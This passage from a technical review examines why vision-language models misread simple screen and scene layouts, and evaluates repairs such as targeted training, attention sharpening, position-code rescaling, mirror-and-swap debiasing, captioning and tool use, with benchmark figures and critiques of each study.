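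A model can also sometimes hit the target by clicking where such targets usually are, because the generated screenshots share a fixed design, with a toolbar at the top and a list on the left. Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked on the target for 22.0% of the instructions, and still did so for 14.8% when the researchers replaced each screenshot with one from another question about the same relation.

The evidence is strong that these models rarely reverse left and right when their click lands on one of the two candidates, but it is weaker on why they so often miss both. These models date from May 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may click much more accurately, since GPT-6 Astra came close to the human score for locating described objects in the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues.

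### Two marked candidates

Jahin and Parvez removed the need to search for the elements by putting a numbered mark on each of the two candidates and asking the model to name the correct number. GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, so it can usually apply the relation once it is shown the candidates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 22% to 57%, and OS-Atlas-Base-7B, a model specialized in operating computers, rose from 10% to 52%.

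With two marks, however, random choice would score 50%, so OS-Atlas may have been guessing, and Qwen was only slightly better than chance. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40% with marks, up from 31%. Jahin and Parvez suggest that it had less to gain because it already located elements well. That can't explain a score below 50%, especially as it nearly always chose correctly when it clicked on a candidate without marks. Perhaps the new answer format caused problems.

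GPT-5's 87% is an upper bound on what marking could achieve in practice, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide what to mark. In ordinary use, a separate program would have to find the elements to mark. It could miss the right one, and it might mark dozens, so the model would have to choose among many marks instead of two.

Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the relation and work through the task step by step helped much less, raising its accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points. The model typically named the relation correctly and then gave the wrong coordinates.

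### Do models notice a broken layout?

Gui and colleagues had models compare their generated pages with the original designs and revise the code, but this did little to bring the pages closer to the designs. On the 128 complex pages, the average pixel difference for GPT-4o was 64.9 before revision and 64.8 after it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it rose from 66.0 to 67.2. The researchers also tried using a model to judge which of two copies was closer to the original, but found it too unreliable and used a formula instead.

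Newer models have a similar problem when they have no original to compare with. In *ScreenProof*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted faults into the code of phone screens and asked models to draw a box around anything wrong. "General" faults would be wrong in any design. Examples are overlapping elements, text that runs off the screen and sections in the wrong order. "Style" faults make one element inconsistent with the rest of its page. The researchers also included 607 screens with no inserted faults. The table compares two commercial models with ProofJudge, a 9-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained for the task.

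| Model | Clean real screens flagged (%) | Clean generated screens flagged (%) | General faults found (%) | Style faults found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 | 18 | 38 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 36 | 45 | 32 |
| ProofJudge | 2 | 9 | 59 | 25 |

The five leading models in the study had false alarm rates of 18–62% on clean real screens and 18–82% on clean generated ones. They found 47–72% of text layout faults, such as lines that touch or words broken in the middle.

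These error rates make the models hard to use as automatic inspectors. Suppose 20 of 100 generated screens have a general fault. At its error rates, Gemini 4 Argon would find the fault on about 8 of them and raise a false alarm on about 14 of the 80 clean screens. Some alarms may be justified, since a check of 481 test items found 85 with wrong labels, but leaving those items out hardly changed the overall scores.

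Part of the difficulty is again finding the faulty element. When Sun and colleagues put a red box around it and asked what was wrong, leading models named the defect in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. In the main test, a model got no credit if its own box overlapped too little with the correct one.

ScreenProof doesn't directly test whether models catch their own layout errors, because the researchers inserted the faults. A model might find its own errors harder to notice if it misreads the finished page in the same way it misread the original. Some errors are also impossible to detect without the original. For example, three buttons in a column can look normal, so even an ideal inspector couldn't detect the error without knowing that they should form a row.

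A model can check a page more reliably if it doesn't depend on the picture alone. Lei and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 open generated websites in a browser, click through them and run small programs that read the properties of each element. With a fixed checklist, its scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings, although the ratings covered far more than layout. In the three-button example, such a program could confirm that the buttons share a vertical position and so form a row on the page. But it couldn't check how they were arranged in the screenshot, so a model that had misread the row as a column would write a column, check for one and find no error.

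## What the attempted repairs show about the causes

Checking a finished page can't correct a misread screenshot, so many researchers have tried to improve how models read screenshots. Each attempt tests an explanation of the errors. If sharpening a model's attention helps, for example, poor attention may have been the problem. But a repair can also compensate for a weakness it doesn't address, just as larger print helps people read in dim light as well as people with poor eyesight.

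The most informative repairs change one part of a system and leave the rest alone. Tong and colleagues, for example, mixed a second encoder's features into LLaVA. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou replaced only the caption score and recovered the left-right distinction from unchanged encoders, so the scoring was clearly at fault in that case. Repairs to complete vision-language models are harder to interpret.

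### Practice on the same tasks

If models fail at simple layouts because they have seen too few examples, more examples should help. *Do You See Me* tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 67,000 new pairs of pictures and questions, generated in the same way as the benchmark's own. Kanade and Ganu applied LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, to both the encoder and the language model. They report that average accuracy rose from 40.91% to 51.75%.

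| Task | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Humans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a pattern to its exact copy | 50.4 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| Count shapes of one kind | 19.6 | 49.6 | 100.0 |
| Match an incomplete shape | 63.1 | 75.9 | 91.7 |
| Find a pattern in visual noise | 27.8 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Count shapes in one direction from a grid cell | 40.7 | 46.2 | 92.6 |
| Read letters made of blocks | 3.0 | 13.3 | 77.8 |
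| Count shapes of one kind and color | 81.9 | 60.8 | 100.0 |

(The seven scores after training average 54.3%, not 51.75%, so the gain may really be about 13 points.)

The grid task is the closest to simple layout. A typical question is how many solid circles are above the triangle in row 3, column 2. Training raised accuracy by only 5.5 points, and even that gain is uncertain, because the same untrained model scored 40.7% here but 25.4% in the paper's main comparison. A change in test conditions apparently affected the score more than training did.

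Kanade and Ganu conclude that the models' perceptual limits are "foundational" and that more data of this kind won't remove them. A single training run is weak support for such a broad claim. The model became much worse at counting colored shapes, which it had done fairly well before, so the training itself must have caused some of the remaining errors. Perhaps a small set of added weights couldn't serve seven tasks at once. The experiment also doesn't test whether the gains carry over to new kinds of layout, because the training pictures followed the benchmark's design.

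### Practice on a model's own reconstructions

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs*, start from a different explanation, which is that models have the spatial knowledge but don't use it when they answer in words. They observed that models can often write code that rebuilds a scene of cubes, spheres and other simple solids, yet fail at easier questions about the same picture.

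In this training method, the model first receives pictures of simple solids and writes code for a 3D graphics library to recreate each scene. A program then discards unusable code and converts the rest into lists of objects, positions, spatial relations, and questions with answers. Finally, the researchers train the same model on this material. No person labels anything, so the model learns from its own reconstructions, including their mistakes.

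The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 new scenes of the same kind. The relation questions include depth as well as flat layout.

| Type of question | Direct answers, before → after (%) | Reasoning in words first, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 35.7 → 41.7 | 29.0 → 43.0 |
| Counting | 72.0 → 79.3 | 61.0 → 79.3 |
| Comparison | 3.5 → 41.7 | 36.5 → 40.0 |
| Whether an object is present | 97.9 → 92.2 | 88.7 → 91.5 |
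| Exact coordinates | 0.0 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 2.0 |

The largest gain, on comparison questions, probably has little to do with perception. The untrained model could already answer 36.5% of them when it reasoned in words first, so training seems mainly to have taught it to give short answers that the grading program accepts. The gain on relations is smaller, but it appears in both columns.

The training carried over to new arrangements of the same solids, but it is doubtful that it carried over to photographs. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench rose from 70.3% to 80.0%, although the model had trained only on drawn scenes. But elsewhere in the paper, the untrained model scored 80.4% on the same questions under a different test setup. On the three-dimensional part, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.1% with training, while the untrained model reached 92.9%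 under the other setup. The training may have taught the model the answer format that the first setup expected. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gained only 1.4 points on the two-dimensional part and lost 5.2 on the three-dimensional part.

The researchers also repeated the procedure with realistic pictures of cluttered rooms. The model's reconstructions contained about 10 objects per scene, although the typical scene had 26. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy when answering directly rose from 25.5% to 28.0%, a gain of about four questions. A wider range of objects might help. The scenes of solids contain only six shapes, and Yamamoto and colleagues found that variety of objects mattered more than variety of layouts in their small models.

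### Which component the training improved

Cui, Yang and colleagues examined four public versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that other developers had trained further on spatial tasks. In all four, mirroring the encoder's position code made the model give the answer for the flipped photograph about as often as it did in the original model. The further training evidently had not changed how the models get left and right from the encoder.

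The researchers then swapped components between the original model and SpatialLadder, the version whose accuracy had improved most. The original encoder paired with SpatialLadder's language model showed the entire gain on CV-Bench's relation questions. SpatialLadder's encoder paired with the original language model scored 4.1 points below the original model. The training therefore seems to have improved how the language model uses features that were already adequate. The second pairing's low score may partly reflect a mismatch, because each encoder had adapted to a different language model. This test also covered only one trained model, and training on other data might improve the encoder instead.

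### Sharper attention

Models may have the information but attend to the wrong part of the picture. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that attention patterns differ substantially between familiar relations, such as "on the left side of", and unfamiliar ones, such as "in front of". Their method, AdaptVis, adjusts the model's attention as it answers, without any training.

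To see how such an adjustment works, let a_j be the attention score of image region j. The share of attention that the region gets is

share_j = e^(β·a_j) / Σ_k e^(β·a_k)

In an unmodified model, β, the multiplier on attention scores, is 1. If an image has only two regions, a cup with a score of 2 and a background with a score of 1, the cup gets 73% of the attention. Raising β to 2 increases the cup's share to 88%, and lowering β to 0.5 reduces it to 62%. AdaptVis raises β to sharpen attention when the model is confident of its answer, and lowers β to spread attention over more of the picture when the model is unsure.

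Chen, Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 50 percentage points on benchmarks such as What'sUp and VSR, a collection of statements about photographs, with negligible extra computation. The method doesn't change the encoder, so a gain of that size suggests that the features already contained much of the necessary information. The 50-point gain is not typical, however, and sharpening attention could make some errors worse. If a model is confident but attending to the wrong cup, sharpening would increase its attention to that cup. A blank-image control would also be useful, because when Liao and colleagues amplified a spatial signal inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of the gain also appeared with a gray image.

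Other methods adjust only some of the attention heads. *Counting Circuits* (2026) sets β = α·γ separately for each head that matters for counting, where γ is the head's measured importance and α is at least 1. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that strengthening the heads involved in spatial tasks improved accuracy and that removing them reduced it. The drop after removal shows that the model needs these heads, but doesn't show that weakness in them caused the original errors.

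Measurements of attention are easy to misread. Kanade and Ganu found that the shapes a question asked about received only 9.79% of the attention in the encoder of Phi-4, a small open model, and they call this a critical bottleneck. But we can't tell whether 9.79% is low without knowing how much of the picture those shapes cover. If they cover 5%, evenly spread attention would give them only 5%.

### A rescaled position code

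Researchers can also change how strongly position affects attention. In the earlier example of a rotary code, patch B's score depended on its column relative to patch A. A factor s makes the rotation faster or slower:

score = cos(90° + s · 30° · (w_B − w_A))

With s = 1, the score is 0.5 when B is just left of A and −0.5 when it is just right. Doubling s moves these scores further apart, to 0.87 and −0.87. But a patch four columns to the right now also scores 0.87, the same as one just to the left. Faster rotation therefore separates near neighbors better but can confuse distant patches. Real encoders combine many rotation speeds, which limits this problem.

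Cui, Yang and colleagues report that another team rescaled the rotation speeds in the vision encoder and mostly improved benchmark accuracy. This fits the evidence that left and right come from the encoder's code, but overall scores can rise without left–right answers improving. *Beyond Semantics* reports a gain of about three points from shortening visual tokens, but that gain may also have had causes unrelated to position.

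### Mirrored pictures and swapped questions

Another approach takes the model's biases as given and tries to cancel them. Suppose a cup is to the right of a plate, but the model is biased toward answering "left". Its preference is the score for "left" minus the score for "right". The visual evidence contributes −1 and the bias always adds 1.5, so the total is 0.5 and the model wrongly answers "left".

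| Picture | Object asked about | Evidence | Habit | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cup | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | "left", wrong |
| Mirrored | Cup | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | "left", correct |
| Original | Plate | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | "left", correct |
| Mirrored | Plate | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | "left", wrong |

Mirroring the picture reverses the correct answer, and so does swapping the objects in the question. Doing both restores it. We therefore subtract the two middle scores and add the other two:

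(0.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 0.5) / 4 = −1

The habit cancels, and the result correctly puts the cup on the right. Counting the four answers as votes would have produced a tie.

Mirroring also removes biases about particular objects. If the model tends to answer that cups are to the right of plates, that tendency affects the original and mirrored pictures equally, so the subtraction cancels it. Swapping the objects in the question corrects a different error. Suppose both objects are in the right half of the picture and the model answers "right" for any object there. Mirroring alone can't correct this, because the answer changes to "left" in the mirrored picture, just as it would if the model were responding to the relation between the objects. But the model gives the same answer when the objects are swapped, so the combined score is zero.

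But if the model has no usable evidence about where the cup is, canceling its biases leaves a score of zero and no basis for an answer. The method also can't remove errors that are mirrored along with the picture. If the model mistakes a bowl on the other side of the plate for the cup, it will make the same mistake in the mirrored picture, and all four answers will agree on the wrong side. They will also agree on the wrong side if the model consistently reverses the words "left" and "right".

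Xiong, Zhang and colleagues use this idea in *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026). Their method, Relation-Orbit, computes eight likelihoods for a claim, one for each combination of two pictures, two relation words and two orders of the objects. It combines them into a score and accepts the claim only if the score passes a threshold chosen on separate data. When the researchers aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted claims, Relation-Orbit accepted more claims on average than a simpler rule for every pairing of two datasets and four models. The simpler rule used the same eight likelihoods, so the improvement came from how Relation-Orbit combined them.

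This approach suits the errors that Cui, Yang and colleagues observed, because in most of them the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. It would be risky where mirroring changes more than the layout, as in pictures that contain text or medical scans in which "left" means the patient's left.

### Putting the picture into words or code

A description might help a model that can perceive a drawing but struggles to answer questions about it. Singh, Gupta and Garg (2025) tried this in *Are VLMs Really Blind* on eight tasks, most of them adapted from BlindTest. A language model picked keywords from the question, such as "count, intersections, circles", and the vision-language model wrote a caption using them. Gemini Flash then answered the question from the caption.

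With descriptions, average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 58.0% for GPT-4o mini, from 27.6% to 40.8% for PaliGemma, and from 39.6% to 44.0% for Gemini Flash. Only the Gemini Flash comparison uses the same model to answer throughout, so the larger gains may come partly from having Gemini answer the questions. Descriptions helped little with counting the rows and columns of a grid, where accuracy rose from 13% to 15% for Gemini and from 48% to 54% for GPT-4o mini, and stayed at 6% for PaliGemma. They may not help at all with simple photographs, since every vision-language model that Song and colleagues tested did better with the picture than with a written version of the scene.

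Asking for step-by-step reasoning has mixed effects. In *Do You See Me*, it raised accuracy on the grid task from 28.9% to 35.9%, but lowered it from 74.1% to 55.2% on matching patterns and from 57.7% to 48.2% on incomplete shapes. Kanade and Ganu explain that a grid is easy to describe cell by cell, whereas a description of an irregular shape loses details that matter, and the model then reasons from that flawed description. The evidence that reasoning hurts perception therefore applies more to shapes than to layout, though it isn't limited to shapes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, reasoning in words lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench from 75.9% to 53.3%.

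Models can also make mistakes when they describe a picture in code, even though code is more exact than prose. Kanade and Ganu had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet redraw each picture as SVG code and then answer from the code alone. On a small sample of the grid task, accuracy fell from 25.9% to 18.5% for GPT-4o and to 11.1% for Claude. Liu and colleagues let models keep the picture while writing code for the scene, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on scenes of simple solids from 45.5% to 51.9%. Ordinary reasoning in words raised it slightly more, to 52.8%, so the code itself probably wasn't what helped.

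A change of format can also look like a repair. When Kanade and Ganu added answer options to a shape-counting task, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.8%. They suggest that the model exploited cues in the options. Guessing explains the rise equally well. If there were four options and GPT-4o guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score 23.2% plus a quarter of the remaining 76.8%, or 42.4%.

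### Edited pictures and tools

Some methods change the picture instead of the question. For example, marking the two candidates on a screen greatly improved GPT-5's choices. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (Kim, Shimose and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of automating such changes on four BlindTest tasks. In SketchPad, an existing method, the model writes code for each question to crop, mark or analyze the picture. In SEVEX, which the paper introduces, an AI agent tries many ideas on 30 sample pictures and chooses one procedure for the whole task.

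SketchPad lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy from 65.6% to 47.4% and used about twelve times as many tokens. On overlapping shapes, accuracy dropped from 50.4% to 16.3%. Kim and colleagues argue that the model selects tools without information about how its perception fails. If it misreads the picture at the start, it may also crop or mark the wrong place.

SEVEX raised the average to 72.4%. Most of the gain came from counting line intersections, where accuracy rose from 73.0% to 90.5%. The other three tasks gained only 2 to 5 points. For the intersections, SEVEX found a procedure that shows Gemini a few solved examples. The examples add no detail about the new drawing, so the encoder must already have captured enough to answer many of the questions that Gemini had been getting wrong. Probes of smaller models had supported the same conclusion for this task.

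The best procedure differed from model to model. For Claude Sonnet 4, SEVEX divided the drawing into three overlapping pieces and combined the counts, which raised accuracy from 66.3% to 87.8%. The procedure it found for GPT-4o, cropping important regions, lowered Claude's accuracy to 35.0%. This suggests that the models don't all fail for the same reason.

Newer models can crop, enlarge and measure pictures as part of their reasoning. Using Python nearly doubled Kimi K3's score on ZeroBench. In *ResVision*, closer inspection helped more with fine detail than with following lines. When enlarging a picture helps, missing detail was probably part of the problem. A program that measures coordinates, however, supplies the layout, so the model doesn't have to perceive it. Success then shows that the model could identify what to measure.

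### Cost, gains and leading models

The table compares the repairs using the results closest to flat layout.

| Repair | Extra cost | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on similar pictures (*Do You See Me*) | Training on 67,000 examples | 40.7% → 46.2% on grids | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Practice on own reconstructions (Liu and colleagues) | Writing and filtering code, then training | 35.7% → 41.7% on relations | Five open models with 3–8 billion parameters; result for Qwen3-VL-8B |
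| Attention adjustment (Chen, Zhu and colleagues) | Negligible | Up to 50 points | Requires access to a model's internals |
| Mirror and swap (Xiong and colleagues) | Eight likelihoods per claim | More claims accepted at a 10% error target | Four models, none of them retrained |
| Keyword captions (Singh and colleagues) | Keywords, a caption and a separate answer | 39.6% → 44.0% | Gemini Flash |
| Searched procedures (Kim and colleagues) | A search worth about 3,400 ordinary questions, then 8% more tokens | 65.6% → 72.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash; also GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 |
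| Scene code before answering (Liu and colleagues) | A full program per question | −3.8 to +2.2 points on two-dimensional CV-Bench | Eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro |

The gains aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how much room they leave for improvement. Researchers tried only one repair in the table, writing scene code, on models that were among the strongest in early 2026, and it made almost no difference to flat layout. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.1% on CV-Bench's two-dimensional questions with or without it. Attention adjustment has the largest reported gain and adds almost no computation, but outside researchers can't apply it to commercial models whose developers keep the weights private, so it is unknown whether it would still help a model that already answers nearly all of What'sUp correctly.
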